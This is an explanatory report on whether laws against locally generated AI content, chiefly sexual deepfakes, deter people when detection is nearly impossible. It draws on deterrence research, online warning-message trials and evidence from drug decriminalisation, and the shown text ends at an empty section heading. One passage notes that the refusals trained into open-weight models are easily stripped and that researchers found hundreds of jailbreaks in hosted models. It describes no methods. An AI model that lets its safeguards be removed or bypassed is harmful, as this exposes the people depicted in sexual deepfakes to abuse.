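# Do unenforceable AI rules change behavior? Laws on locally generated content, deterrence and social norms

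## What local generation is and what "unenforceable" means

Local generation means making images, video, sound or text with an artificial intelligence (AI) model on one's own device, with no outside service that could refuse, log or report the request. Some of what people can make this way is illegal. The main example is the sexual deepfake, a realistic sexual or intimate image, video or recording of an identifiable person, made or altered without that person's consent. Since February 2026, creating such an image of an adult has been a crime in England and Wales, even if the maker never shows it to anyone. The police have no ordinary way of noticing when a person does this at home. The question is whether people and companies still change what they do because of a rule that almost nobody is punished for breaking. Lawmakers faced similar questions when they banned the copying of music and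 drugs that people take in private.

### Running a model at home

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers learned in training that turn an input into an output. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests through a website or an app, or it can publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of AI risks, lists the image generator Midjourney v7 among the models that users can reach only through a company's own application, and Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 among those that people can run on their own computers. It puts the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks, so a user who runs a model locally for privacy gives up little capability.

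Using one takes little expertise. A person downloads the weights from a hosting site such as Hugging Face or Civitai, opens them in a free program and types a description of what they want. The computer does the calculation and the program saves a picture to the disk. With a text model the procedure is the same and the result is a paragraph. Once the files are on the machine, it can work without an internet connection. (Someone who runs the same weights on a rented server is not generating locally in this sense, since the firm that owns the server could cut them off.)

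Two versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, together had about 5 million downloads a month on Hugging Face when Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) surveyed the hosting sites for *Deepfakes on Demand*. Users also train models further on a small set of pictures until they reproduce a particular style or face, and can share the result as a small add-on file. On Civitai, Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 model variants that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. People can make these variants on consumer-grade computers.

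It is harder to say how many of those files serve a sexual purpose. Only 14.5% also carried the tag "sexy", but Civitai forbids sexual depictions of real people, which gives uploaders a reason to hide that purpose. The hosting sites' figures also don't show how many images each downloaded file produced, which could be none or thousands.

The operator of a hosted service can refuse a forbidden request by screening it, filtering the output or closing the account. It can also keep a log, which investigators may later obtain, and its staff or software can see the request and report it. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an essay on biological weapons from The Counterfactual, explains that a downloaded model has no logging, no telemetry (automatic reports back to the developer) and typically no way for anyone to know of a misuse. The person in the picture doesn't witness anything either, because generating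 an image takes only an old photo, whereas taking a covert photograph means getting near the victim.

A downloaded model may still decline a request, because developers can train refusals into the weights, but this barrier is weak. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a joint research agenda, describes the safeguards on released models as relatively easy to remove and the spread of the weights as irreversible. Safeguards on hosted models can also be bypassed. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. xAI and Google can patch those models afterwards, but a developer can't patch copies that other people have downloaded.

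Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, have seen offenders on dark-web forums warn one another against using cloud services because of surveillance and data retention. The analysts report in *Harm without limits* (2026) that some forums ban members who try these services. Fear of exposure seems to have led these offenders to switch tools rather than stop, though they are committed offenders and may have little in common with a curious teenager.

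Police cannot see local generation as it happens, but it leaves some traces. Hosting sites count downloads, the files stay on the disk, and a picture sometimes carries metadata naming the model and software used to make it, though users can often remove this metadata.

### Four things a rule can forbid

Lawmakers who want to reduce a type of content can restrict making it, possessing it, sharing it or supplying the tools to make it. Some of these acts are much more visible than others.

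A creation offence is a crime that a person commits by making the content, even if nobody else ever sees it. The one for England and Wales is in section 138 of the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought it into force on 6 February 2026. Creation offences are the hardest to enforce against local generation, because making an image is quick and involves nobody else.

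Possession offences, which cover keeping or viewing the content, are slightly easier to enforce than offences of making it. South Korea added one for sexual deepfakes to its Act on Special Cases Concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes, after thousands of such images circulated on Telegram in 2024. Keeping a file is as private as making it, but it lasts longer, which gives other people more time to come across the file. Governments can also create opportunities to search devices. Officers at the UK border may now require a traveller to unlock a device if they reasonably suspect that it holds child sexual abuse material, according to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*.

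Detection is realistic for distribution offences, which cover sharing the content or threatening to share it, because sharing needs a recipient and usually a platform. The UK's Online Safety Act prohibits sharing sexual deepfakes, but critics faulted it for not prohibiting their generation. All fifty US states have outlawed the non-consensual online sharing of sexual images, though it is not yet clear how those laws apply to AI-made pictures, as Harvard Gazette's *How AI deepfakes have skirted revenge porn laws* explains. Encrypted channels make some sharing harder to detect.

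A tool ban prohibits supplying software or services that produce the forbidden content. The European Union's Regulation 2026/1744, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bans placing AI systems on the market if their purpose is to make sexual deepfakes, or if such output is reasonably foreseeable and they lack adequate safeguards. ComplexDiscovery's *Three jurisdictions, two weeks* describes this rule as a step earlier in the supply chain than American and British rules on taking down what someone has already posted. Suppliers' breaches are the easiest to see because suppliers have to be findable to get customers. A company with offices and revenue in Europe is also easy to fine.

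The EU ban, however, hardly applies to people using AI at home. It forbids some use as well as supply, but only use by a "deployer", which the AI Act defines, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, to exclude anyone using a system for "a personal non-professional activity". The ban also comes after some model weights are already in circulation. Hosting sites can delete their copies, and the International AI Safety Report treats deletion as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a motivated person can find the file elsewhere. The EU's legislators took some account of this in recital 12, in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which makes the corrective measures a provider owes depend partly on how it released the system, including whether the release was open-source.

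One law can combine several of these targets. The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to possess or supply a generator of child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The ban on supply works like any other tool ban, but the ban on possession is hard to enforce because, like every other rule about what people keep on their computers, it applies inside private homes.

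### Three meanings of "unenforceable"

Critics who call a rule unenforceable may mean that nobody can detect the act. This is the usual complaint about local generation. Larger police budgets do little to help, because nothing alerts the extra officers to the act.

They may instead mean that nobody can reach the offender. A website that undresses people in photographs is visible, but its owner may be anonymous or live in a country that ignores foreign regulators. The journalist Chris Köver raised this worry on 2 December 2026, the day the EU ban took effect, in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* ("How the EU wants to curb sexualised deepfakes"), which asks how much a ban can achieve against providers who carry on business in the remotest corners of the internet. In such cases, authorities can try to put pressure on intermediaries, the companies that stand between a maker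 and an audience or a tool, such as model hosts, app stores, search engines and payment processors.

Authorities may also be able to enforce a rule but choose not to, sometimes because money is limited. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, received a little over forty new posts to work on the AI rules, Köver reports, and will presumably have to pick its cases. Others may object to enforcement on principle. Rebecca Tushnet, a First Amendment scholar at Harvard Law School, described to the Harvard Gazette the view that what someone does privately and on their own time "probably shouldn't be a concern of the government". Private companies also leave their own rules unenforced. Hugging Face prohibits content that its subjects have not explicitly agreed to, yet in December 2024 Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 deepfake variants in plain view on the site. They suspect that the company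 mostly waits for complaints.

A rule is practically unenforceable when detection at the moment of the act is so unlikely that the expected penalty (the chance of punishment multiplied by its size) is close to zero. For example, if the fine is £5,000 and the chance of punishment is one in 100,000, an invented figure, the expected penalty is five pence. This is different from a rule that courts decline to uphold. The Internet Watch Foundation notes that a US district court has found that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In that case, the obstacle is the law's validity, however good the evidence.

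### One image, four steps

Suppose that Daniel, who lives in Leeds, generates a sexual image of a colleague on his own computer in March 2026. He has committed the offence in section 138. The chance that anyone detects it that evening is about nil. (Had he asked a stranger online to make the picture for him, there would have been a witness from the start, and the section makes the request itself a crime.)

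If Daniel keeps the image, a partner who borrows the laptop, a technician who repairs it, or police who seize it over something else may find the image. If the monthly chance of discovery were one in a thousand, the chance over three years would be about 3.5%, which is small but not negligible. Magistrates' courts can ordinarily try a minor offence only if prosecutors bring the charge within six months of the act. The legislation allows for later discovery of this offence by giving prosecutors up to three years from the act, provided they also charge within six months of learning of sufficient evidence.

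Then he shows the picture to a friend, and the risk jumps. The friend may laugh, say nothing, or tell the colleague, depending largely on whether the friend thinks Daniel has done something shameful.

Finally, Daniel posts it. His colleague may see it or hear of it, and has good reason to complain. The platform has a record of the account. If he used his own name, he is easy to find. If he hid behind a foreign service, the police know of the crime but may be unable to reach him. The post is also evidence of what he did alone in March. A creation offence that police have no realistic way to enforce when the content is made can therefore become enforceable once it is posted. Most convictions for creation will probably involve people who also did something more visible.

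### How a rule might work anyway, and how to tell

Suppose instead that Daniel considers making the image and does not. One explanation is deterrence. He fears legal punishment, perhaps because he overestimates the chance of discovery or expects that he would be tempted to share the image. Another is an expressive effect, which is a change in beliefs, norms or conduct caused by a law's message rather than its penalties. For example, he may have thought of such images as a joke until Parliament made them a crime.

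A social norm is a shared belief about other people that influences conduct. It is descriptive if it concerns what others do ("everyone at work has tried this") and injunctive if it concerns what they approve of ("my friends would be disgusted"). A person who has internalised a rule holds it as their own and follows it even when nobody is watching. A law can also cause backlash, which is a rise in the forbidden conduct or in approval of it.

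Any assessment of these rules' effects has to distinguish three outcomes: individual conduct (what people make, keep and share), norms (what people think others do and what they think is acceptable), and company behavior (what firms build, host, filter or withdraw). A new offence might leave Daniel's conduct unchanged but make his friend more likely to object and lead a hosting site to delete the file he would have used. Someone who looked only at arrests would miss the changes in norms and company behavior.

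The outcomes also differ in how easy they are to observe. Researchers can read a company's terms of service and check which files are still online. They can survey people about norms, though the answers may not be honest. Private conduct is the hardest to observe, for the same reason that it is hard to police, so studies of it have to rely on anonymous surveys, download counts and the cases that come to light. Those cases overrepresent people who shared what they made.

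## Deterrence when detection is very unlikely

The usual case against a practically unenforceable rule is a piece of arithmetic. The economist Gary Becker laid it out in 1968 in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that treats offenders as people who compare what they would gain from a crime with what they stand to lose. Let *b* be the value of the act to the offender and *f* the size of the punishment, both in money, and let *p* be the probability of punishment. The threat deters if

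*p* × *f* > *b*

The left-hand side is the expected penalty. (This version assumes someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk. Becker's full model uses expected utility, so a cautious person gives up the act at a lower *p*.)

If Daniel values the image of his colleague at £50 and the fine is £1,000, the law deters him only if the chance of punishment is above 50/1,000, or 5%. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected penalty is 10 pence. Parliament would have to set the fine at £500,000 to raise the expected penalty to £50.

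The result depends heavily on *b*. For a mildly curious person who values the image at 50 pence, the threshold falls to one in 2,000. The real chance is still five times too low to deter that person, compared with 500 times too low for Daniel. But someone with mistaken beliefs about the police could easily overestimate the chance by a factor of five.

### Why a harsher penalty does not rescue the rule

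In the formula, a fine 500 times as large makes up for a chance of being caught that is 500 times too small. Raising the fine also looks much cheaper than paying for more police. But people don't seem to respond to the two factors equally. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the National Institute of Justice's summary of the research for US policymakers, ranks the certainty of getting caught far above the punishment as a deterrent. It warns that even draconian penalties are ineffective if offenders see only a slim chance of capture. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin also reads the evidence as showing that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of what follows.

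This is hard to reconcile with Becker's model, in which a cautious person should respond more to a doubling of the fine than to a doubling of the chance of being caught. If offenders respond more to the chance of being caught, either they enjoy risk or they don't weigh small probabilities as the model assumes. For example, someone who treats a one in 10,000 chance as zero will ignore a fine of any size.

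Much of the research concerns offences that police can patrol against, so it doesn't show exactly what happens when detection is close to impossible. It still suggests that a rule on local generation would deter poorly, because lawmakers can easily raise the penalty but hardly change the chance of detection.

Very large penalties have practical problems too. Daniel does not have £500,000, and raising a fine beyond what he can pay does not deter him further. A court could imprison him instead, but that would impose a ruinous sentence on one unlucky man for something that thousands of others did without consequence. If making the image already carries the maximum penalty, Daniel also has less reason to stop before posting it.

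### What people believe about the risk

Daniel does not know the true value of *p*, so he acts on his own estimate. If he thinks the chance is one in ten, his expected penalty is £100 and he leaves the image alone. He might think so because he has read about an arrest or wrongly assumes that the program reports what he types. According to the National Institute of Justice, police deter crime when they strengthen offenders' perception that they will get caught, and one well-publicised case might do that for many people.

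Mistaken beliefs tend to fade, though. Suppose Daniel holds his estimate about as firmly as someone who has seen one capture in ten attempts. Under the standard updating rule, hearing of *n* more images that went undetected lowers his estimate to 1/(10 + *n*). After ten he is at 5%, his break-even point, and after one more, breaking the rule seems worthwhile to him. These numbers are invented. A person who obeys never tests the belief, so it can last for years in someone who never discusses the subject, though it may last only a week in a forum where people compare experiences.

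The criminologist Lawrence Sherman named the stages of this process in his work on police crackdowns. Initial deterrence is the drop in offending at the start, deterrence decay is the fading of that drop, and residual deterrence is whatever outlasts the crackdown. Of the 18 crackdowns he reviewed in 1990, 15 had an initial effect. In most of the long ones, the effect soon began to fade, sometimes while the police were still there in force. In the five cases with later data, offending stayed down for some time after the police had left. Sherman therefore favoured short crackdowns that move from target to target, so that offenders never quite learn the risk.

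A later test in Philadelphia supported only part of this. *Foot Patrol in Violent Crime Hot Spots* (2012) reports that the effect of foot patrols faded in violent areas patrolled for 22 weeks but not in those patrolled for 12 weeks. It found no residual deterrence in any of the areas.

A new law may deter people at first, as a police crackdown does, but without extra policing the effect has to come from the announcement alone. It should fade as people notice that nobody they know has got into trouble. Some anti-piracy laws followed this pattern. There may also be no initial effect. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) shows that after the US passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing sexual deepfakes, and the large site MrDeepFakes went offline, the output of such images on three other sites stayed at or above its expected level. The people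 publishing there were taking a greater risk than people who keep such images at home.

Deterrence depends on people knowing that the law exists. If three in ten people have heard of an offence, its penalties can deter at most those three, plus anyone who correctly guesses that the act is illegal. People also obey laws that they have only imagined. Surveys can measure knowledge of the law, as they have for cannabis and deepfakes.

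### Discovery after the event

The one-in-10,000 figure covers only the evening when Daniel makes the image, not what may happen if he keeps it. Each later route to punishment has several steps, and the chance of the whole route is the chances of its steps multiplied together. The figures below are also invented, and each assumes that the previous step has happened.

| Route | It happens | Police learn of the image and pursue it | Punishment follows | Whole route |
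|---|---|---|---|---|
| He shows or posts the image | 10% | 20% | 10% | 0.20% |
| A partner finds it around a breakup | 5% | 10% | 10% | 0.05% |
| Police seize his device over something else | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.10% |

These routes and the original 0.01% bring the total chance of detection to about 0.36%, 36 times the chance on the night. The expected penalty rises from 10 pence to £3.60, which would deter the mildly curious person with 50 pence at stake, if that person thought so far ahead. Deterring Daniel would still take a fine of nearly £14,000.

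If he means to post the image from the start, the 10% in the top row becomes 100%, the total rises to about 2.2% and the expected penalty rises to £22. If the colleague were also certain to complain and the police certain to act on it, the chance of punishment would exceed 10%, and the £1,000 fine would be more than enough to deter him.

Daniel can remove most of the added risk by deleting the image the same night or never showing it to anyone. The prospect of later discovery is therefore a better reason not to keep or share an image than not to make one. People also tend to give less weight to a penalty that may come in two years than to one that comes tomorrow.

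### Warning messages at the moment of choice

Researchers can rarely watch people decide whether to break a law in private. The closest experiments come from a group led by Jeremy Prichard, a law professor at the University of Tasmania. The group wanted to know whether an on-screen warning would turn people away from child sexual abuse material. They could not ethically use such material, so they built a honeypot, a decoy that records what visitors do. They set up a functioning men's fitness website called GetFit and advertised it on social media to young Australian men.

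*Effects of automated messages on internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) describes the viewing trial, in which GetFit carried a fake advertisement for "barely legal" pornography, a genre with adult performers who look younger. The researchers randomly sent men who clicked on it either straight to the supposed site's landing page or to a full-screen warning first. They then counted how many pressed "enter" on the landing page, which led only to a maintenance notice. One warning told users that police might obtain their IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. Another mentioned possible illegality and arrest. Two others described harm, one to the viewer, who might become aroused by children, and the other to the women shown, who might suffer lasting distress.

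*The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) added results for messages that offered help with pornography use and for a police warning with a picture of an arrest. These groups were part of the same experiment and were compared with the same 100 unwarned men, so the paper is not an independent replication.

*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) reports the sharing trial, which is closer to deepfakes. The bait was a site called Swap My Babe, which promised free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. The warning carried the name of Australia's eSafety Commissioner and read, "It's a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18." Some men also saw a nine-second animation of a man uploading a picture and then getting arrested.

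| Trial and message | Men | Pressed "enter" |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing: no message | 100 | 73% |
| Viewing: harm to viewers, or to the women shown | 74 and 65 | between 51% and 62% |
| Viewing: police may track users | 81 | 51% |
| Viewing: may be illegal and lead to arrest | 99 | 48% |
| Viewing: police may track users, with picture | 117 | 35% |
| Viewing: offer of help | 120 | 40% |
| Viewing: offer of help, with picture | 137 | 47% |
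| Sharing: no message | 102 | 60% |
| Sharing: crime to share, text only | 177 | 43% |
| Sharing: crime to share, with animation | 249 | 38% |

The warnings about law and police clearly worked better than no message. CrimeSolutions, a US government register of crime-prevention programmes, rates the intervention "Effective", though it looked at only one message from each trial. Nobody in either trial ran any real risk of arrest for pressing the button, because the sites did not exist. Warnings of a sentence or two changed what these men did without changing their actual risk, as the argument from perceived risk predicts.

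It is less clear whether messages about illegality worked better than messages about harm. In the viewing trial, the illegality messages did better, and the effects of the harm messages were too small to be statistically reliable. But the harm groups were small, and the researchers compared each message with no message rather than with one another. The sharing trial had no harm message, but its offers of help, which mentioned neither police nor law, worked about as well as its threats. A harm warning did better in Silic and Back's experiment on installing malicious software, which Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues summarise in *Online messages to reduce users' engagement with child sexual abuse material*. In that experiment, 63% of users desisted when told that the software could harm them, compared with 44% when told that it was illegal and that someone was monitoring its use, and 10% with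 no warning.

Some of the effect may come from the interruption alone. Neither Prichard trial included a neutral pop-up, so warned men had an extra screen to click past as well as a message to read. In the sharing trial, the whole reduction happened at that screen. Of the warned men who continued to the landing page, 79% pressed "enter", compared with 64% of the unwarned men who reached it. The warning may have deterred the more hesitant men, or some of them may have left to avoid another click.

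Larger studies on real platforms suggest the same, but their designs are weaker. Google replaced a search warning that focused on reporting illegal images with one that stressed consequences and offered help. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared nine countries that got the new version with five that had no warning, and estimated that the change cut repeat searches within a session by 3.8 percentage points. On Pornhub's British site, users made no further search for such material in 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning, according to the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child-protection charity that helped run the project. Some of those users would have stopped after one search anyway, so the 82% is hard to interpret by itself.

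### From a warned user to an offline one

Daniel, who already has a model on his laptop, differs from the men on GetFit in ways that mostly weaken the case for deterrence. They had clicked on an advertisement while reading about fitness, so they probably had little to gain, and they could find other pornography in seconds. Daniel has chosen a particular woman and set up software for the purpose. The threat to trace an IP address was believable to the men because they were online, but if Daniel understands how local generation works, he knows there is no connection to trace. The trials also recorded only a man's first encounter with a warning, and Prichard and colleagues acknowledge that people can grow used to warnings and ignore them.

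The closest test of warnings on people who feel untraceable comes from Ahmia, a dark web search engine for Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied the warning shown to people searching for child sexual abuse material, and on some days assigned the messages at random. The researchers expected threats of tracing to have little effect on Tor users. A message about harm to children drew the most clicks on a link to a self-help program, with odds 76% higher than for a neutral message, and messages about arrest did moderately well. But none of the wordings measurably changed how many forbidden searches people made. Ahmia had been showing warnings for years and counts searches rather than people, so the study could have missed a modest effect. In a survey reported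 in Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026), three in four searchers who had seen a warning said they had reflected on or changed their behavior, but that figure doesn't separate those who changed from those who only reflected.

All these warnings also depended on a company that could see the request. Daniel has to remember the law unprompted, when he would rather not. A company could still warn him earlier, while he searches for or downloads a tool. *Think Twice Before You Search*, by Nagaraj Rao and Thakur, examines deterrence messages for people who search for non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, and a model host could show something similar on a download page. A warning about police tracking would lose its force as soon as he disconnected, but one about what the image would do to his colleague could still deter him offline if he cared about that.

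## Drug laws: what legal status does when few users are caught

Possessing a drug for personal use is the closest older parallel to making a forbidden image at home. It usually happens in private, everyone involved has agreed to it, and nobody present has much reason to call the police. Governments have changed the penalties many times, so researchers can compare drug use before and after each change. Most of the evidence concerns cannabis.

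Some of these reforms, such as ending jail terms for possession, change only a drug's legality, meaning what the law permits and how it punishes. Others, such as licensing shops, also change its availability. If use rises after the shops open, the cause could be the official approval or the greater availability.

### The yearly risk for a user

In 2023, the last full year before Germany legalised possession, police recorded 173,945 cannabis offences, according to Bindler and Stoica (2026), in *Cannabiskonsum nach Teillegalisierung stabil, Kokain nimmt seit Jahren zu* ("Cannabis use stable after partial legalisation, cocaine use rising for years"). About 4.5 million adults and 340,000 adolescents use the drug at least once a year, by the count in *A quantitative projection of the net health effects of cannabis legalization*. Dividing one by the other gives a rough chance that a user came to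 police attention that year:

173,945 ÷ 4,840,000 ≈ 3.6%

Police may have recorded some people twice, and a recorded offence may not lead to an arrest. Still, *Do Citizens Accurately Perceive Marijuana Sanction Risks?* (MacCoun, Pacula and colleagues, 2008) cites a similar American estimate, a 3% chance of arrest during a year of use.

A daily user with Germany's average risk had about a one in 10,000 chance of getting a police record on any one day, the same as the invented figure for Daniel's evening at the computer. Over ten years, though, the chance of at least one record comes to about 31%, so the ban was not practically unenforceable in the strict sense. The risk also varies widely between users. Police find most drug offences through their own checks, as Bindler and Stoica point out, so someone who carries cannabis through a railway station presumably runs a much higher risk than someone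 who smokes at home.

The home smoker is the better match for Daniel, but the statistics don't separate the two. So on average, drug laws had a better chance of deterring people than a creation offence has. If those laws had little effect, fear of punishment alone is unlikely to have more effect on local generation.

### Do people know their drug law?

About a dozen US states "decriminalised" cannabis possession in the 1970s, which usually meant replacing a possible jail term with a civil penalty. MacCoun and colleagues checked whether residents knew the penalty in their state. They pooled the answers of 135,388 adults in a national drug survey from 2001 to 2003, in which interviewers asked for the maximum penalty for a first offence of possessing an ounce or less. They then compared the answers with each state's law and arrest figures.

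In the 2001 data, 31% of people in decriminalised states said a prison sentence was possible, compared with 33% elsewhere. Just under a third in both groups said they didn't know. Another 6% thought prison was mandatory, which was not true in any state. The number of possession arrests in a state had no detectable relation to what its residents believed. People who had used cannabis in the past year were only slightly better informed.

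People had known the law better when the reforms were new. The table gives results from an earlier survey that MacCoun and colleagues reproduce. It shows the share of high school seniors who thought an adult could go to jail for possessing an ounce or less in private.

| Seniors' home state | 1976 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Decriminalised by April 1976 | 14% | 16% |
| Decriminalised by July 1977 | 58% | 18% |
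| Not decriminalised | 39% | 35% |

The middle row is based on only 135 students in 1976 and 91 in 1980, but the drop is too large to attribute to chance. MacCoun and colleagues suspect that people learn about a law from the publicity around its passage and forget it afterwards. A new offence may therefore be best known in its first few years.

Most early studies found no effect of decriminalisation on cannabis use, even though students at the time could tell which states had decriminalised. Some later studies did find an effect, when adults could barely tell. If penalties worked by changing beliefs about punishment, the effect should have appeared in the early studies rather than the later ones.

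Even people with a strong interest in a reform can misunderstand it. In January 2023, the Canadian province of British Columbia began a three-year pilot that removed criminal penalties for adults carrying up to 2.5 grams of certain drugs, including heroin and cocaine (*Navigating the nexus between British Columbia's public consumption and decriminalization policies*). Some drug users said in interviews for *Awareness and knowledge of drug decriminalization among people who use drugs* that they had often heard the word "decriminalization" but had never learned what it involved.

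*Learning from the Drug Policy Curriculum* reports that some users who did know about the pilot said they felt relief or peace of mind, even though they rarely met the police. Legal status can evidently worry people who are unlikely to be punished, though a few interviews can't show whether anyone took more drugs as a result.

### Softer penalties with the same supply

The Netherlands changed penalties and supply at different times, which helps separate their effects. The Dutch stopped punishing people for possessing small amounts of cannabis in the 1970s, but commercial "coffeeshops" selling it spread rapidly only later. Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter compared the available surveys over time and with surveys from other places. MacCoun and colleagues report that the two found no measurable effect on use in the first decade and tentatively attributed a later rise to the shops. The surveys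 were sparse, and something else could have caused the rise, but the timing is what one would expect if availability mattered more than the penalty.

The American evidence is less clear, partly because the label "decriminalised" often doesn't match the law. By 2001, five of the twelve states known as decriminalised still treated minor possession as a crime, while seven states without the label had made it a non-criminal offence. Pacula, Chriqui and King, in *Marijuana Decriminalization*, found that recent use was higher in states with the label, even after accounting for the details of each law.

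That could reflect the law's symbolic force, with the reputation for tolerance mattering more than the actual penalty. It could also reflect prior norms, since states where many people already use cannabis, or don't mind others using it, are more likely to pass a famous reform.

In January 2004 the British government moved cannabis from Class B, the middle of three legal categories of drugs, down to Class C, and police began giving warnings for most adult possession. In January 2009 the government moved it back to Class B. If the classification strongly influenced people, use should have risen after 2004 and fallen after 2009. In the British Crime Survey, a household survey covering England and Wales, past-year cannabis use among adults fell from almost 11% just before the downgrade to about 8% five years later. It kept falling for a while after the drug returned to Class B. The simplest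 explanation is that a downward trend continued through both changes, though without a comparison group nobody can rule out a small effect.

An earlier experiment in the London borough of Lambeth had a clearer effect on policing. After the borough depenalised cannabis possession, police recorded more cannabis offences, according to Bindler and Stoica's summary. Officers also shifted effort to other crimes, which they solved more often, and crime fell. Recorded cannabis offences can therefore rise after a reform even if cannabis use does not.

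Portugal went further in July 2001 by making possession of up to ten days' supply of any drug an administrative offence. Police still stop users, but they refer them to a local panel that can send them to treatment or impose minor sanctions. Opponents had feared a sharp rise in drug use, but general population surveys in the following years showed only modest changes. Portugal also expanded treatment in the same period, so the later improvements in its heroin problem are weak evidence about the effect of legal status.

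Oregon's Measure 110, which voters passed in 2020, replaced criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of drugs with a $100 fine that users could cancel by calling a health hotline. The measure took effect in February 2021, and state lawmakers made possession a crime again from September 2024. Possession arrests fell steeply in between. The effect on drug use is much less clear, because most of the research measures overdose deaths, which mostly reflect how dangerous the drugs are rather than how many people take them. Deaths were rising as fentanyl, a very potent opioid, spread through the state's drug supply. The public came to view the reform less favorably, but that doesn't show that people came to view drug use less favorably too.

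### Separating access from the wish to use

Legalisation with shops gives more people access and also removes the stigma of breaking the law. In 2016 two economists, Jacobi and Sovinsky, in *Marijuana on Main Street?*, tried to separate access from preferences using Australian data. They start from the fact that a person uses cannabis only if they can get it and want it:

P(use) = P(access) × P(use, given access)

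Suppose that 60 people in 100 know where to get cannabis and 15 of them use it. Use is 15% overall but 25% among those with access. If the other 40 gained access and were equally keen, 10 of them would start and the total would reach 25%. But people who want cannabis go looking for a dealer, so the other 40 are probably less interested. If they used it at half the rate, the total would reach only 20%. (These figures are invented.)

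Jacobi and Sovinsky confirm that access is not random in this way, and show that estimates that ignore this are biased. They predict that legalisation would raise use by 48% on average, to 19.4% of people, but by only 28% among those under 30. The rise may be smaller for young people because more of them can already get the drug.

Higher prices could offset some of this. To keep teenage use constant after legalisation, cannabis would have to cost $158 a gram, about four times its price under prohibition, according to a summary from the American Economic Association. A newer study by the economist Pluas Lopez finds that a 10% price cut raises legal use by 9%, mostly through new users. It also finds that reducing access to drug traffickers lowers both legal and illegal use.

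All these figures come from simulations, so they depend on assumptions about people who have never had the choice. They do show how a ban could reduce drug use by making sellers scarce and drugs expensive, without changing anybody's mind about drugs.

### Germany's 2024 law

Germany has come unusually close to changing only the legal status of cannabis. Since 1 April 2024, adults have been allowed to possess limited amounts and to grow it at home or in non-commercial clubs, but shops still may not sell it for recreational use. Manthey, Kalke and colleagues (2026) published the second interim report of the official evaluation, *Evaluation des Konsumcannabisgesetzes (EKOCAN)*, two years after the change. The final results are due in April 2028.

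*Short-term effects of cannabis legalisation in Germany on driving under the influence* (Schranz, Knoche-Becker and colleagues, 2026) is the best test so far of the law's effect on use. The researchers surveyed adults in Germany and in Austria, where cannabis stayed illegal, a few months before the German law and again seven to nine months after it. Use grew faster in the German sample, as they had predicted, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a slight fall in German use relative to Austria to a relative rise of about four percentage points. A large increase is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible.

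People may also admit more readily to using cannabis once it is no longer a crime, which would exaggerate any rise in a survey. Wastewater measurements avoid this problem. The evaluators used 3,239 measurements of cannabis residue from 15 cities and found no significant short-term effect, according to Business of Cannabis' *Germany’s Cannabis Reform Shows No Signs of Harm its Critics Predicted* (2026), a trade publication's account of the report.

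*One year after partial legalisation in Germany* (Orth, Eckhardt and Nitzsche, 2026) draws on twelve national surveys of young people going back to 2008. Between 2023 and 2025, cannabis use did not change significantly among adolescents or young women. It rose among young men, but it had been rising since 2008. More detailed figures come from BIÖG, the federal public health institute that runs these surveys, and from a presentation by the drug researcher Werse (2026).

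| Measure | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cannabis offences | 173,945 (2023) | 78,987 (2024) | Bindler and Stoica |
| Adults, past-year use, Germany | 12.1% (late 2023) | 14.4% (winter 2024–25) | Schranz and colleagues |
| Men aged 18–25, past-year use | 26.9% (2023) | 31.6% (2025) | BIÖG |
| Everyone aged 18–25, past-month use | 12.0% (2021) | 12.4% (2025) | Werse |
| Adolescents, past-month use | 3.5% (2021) | 2.5% (2025) | Werse |
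| Perceived availability, aged 18–25 | 31.4% (2023) | 39.2% (2025) | BIÖG |
| Users who mainly grow their own | 5.4% (early 2024) | 21.4% (late 2025) | Business of Cannabis |

Policing changed most. Recorded offences fell by more than half, even though the 2024 figure covers three months under the old law and includes some newly created offences. Bindler and Stoica attribute the fall mainly to a change in what is counted, since possession that used to be a crime no longer is. Police officers also told the evaluators that finding a little cannabis on someone no longer gives them a reason to start a wider investigation.

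Perceptions of the risks of cannabis stayed largely stable after legalisation, and young people became slightly more likely to consider it risky. Few of them seem to have taken legalisation as a sign that the drug is harmless.

Three medical societies complain in DGPPN's *Cannabis-Evaluation* (2026) that the second report is too positive and plays down a rise in problematic patterns of use. UKE, the Hamburg university hospital involved in the evaluation, lists among the project's publications a paper by three of the evaluators on an increase in cannabis-specific hospital admissions after the reform. Both increases are compatible with a stable number of users, because existing users may be taking more or stronger cannabis.

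### Symbolic force or something else?

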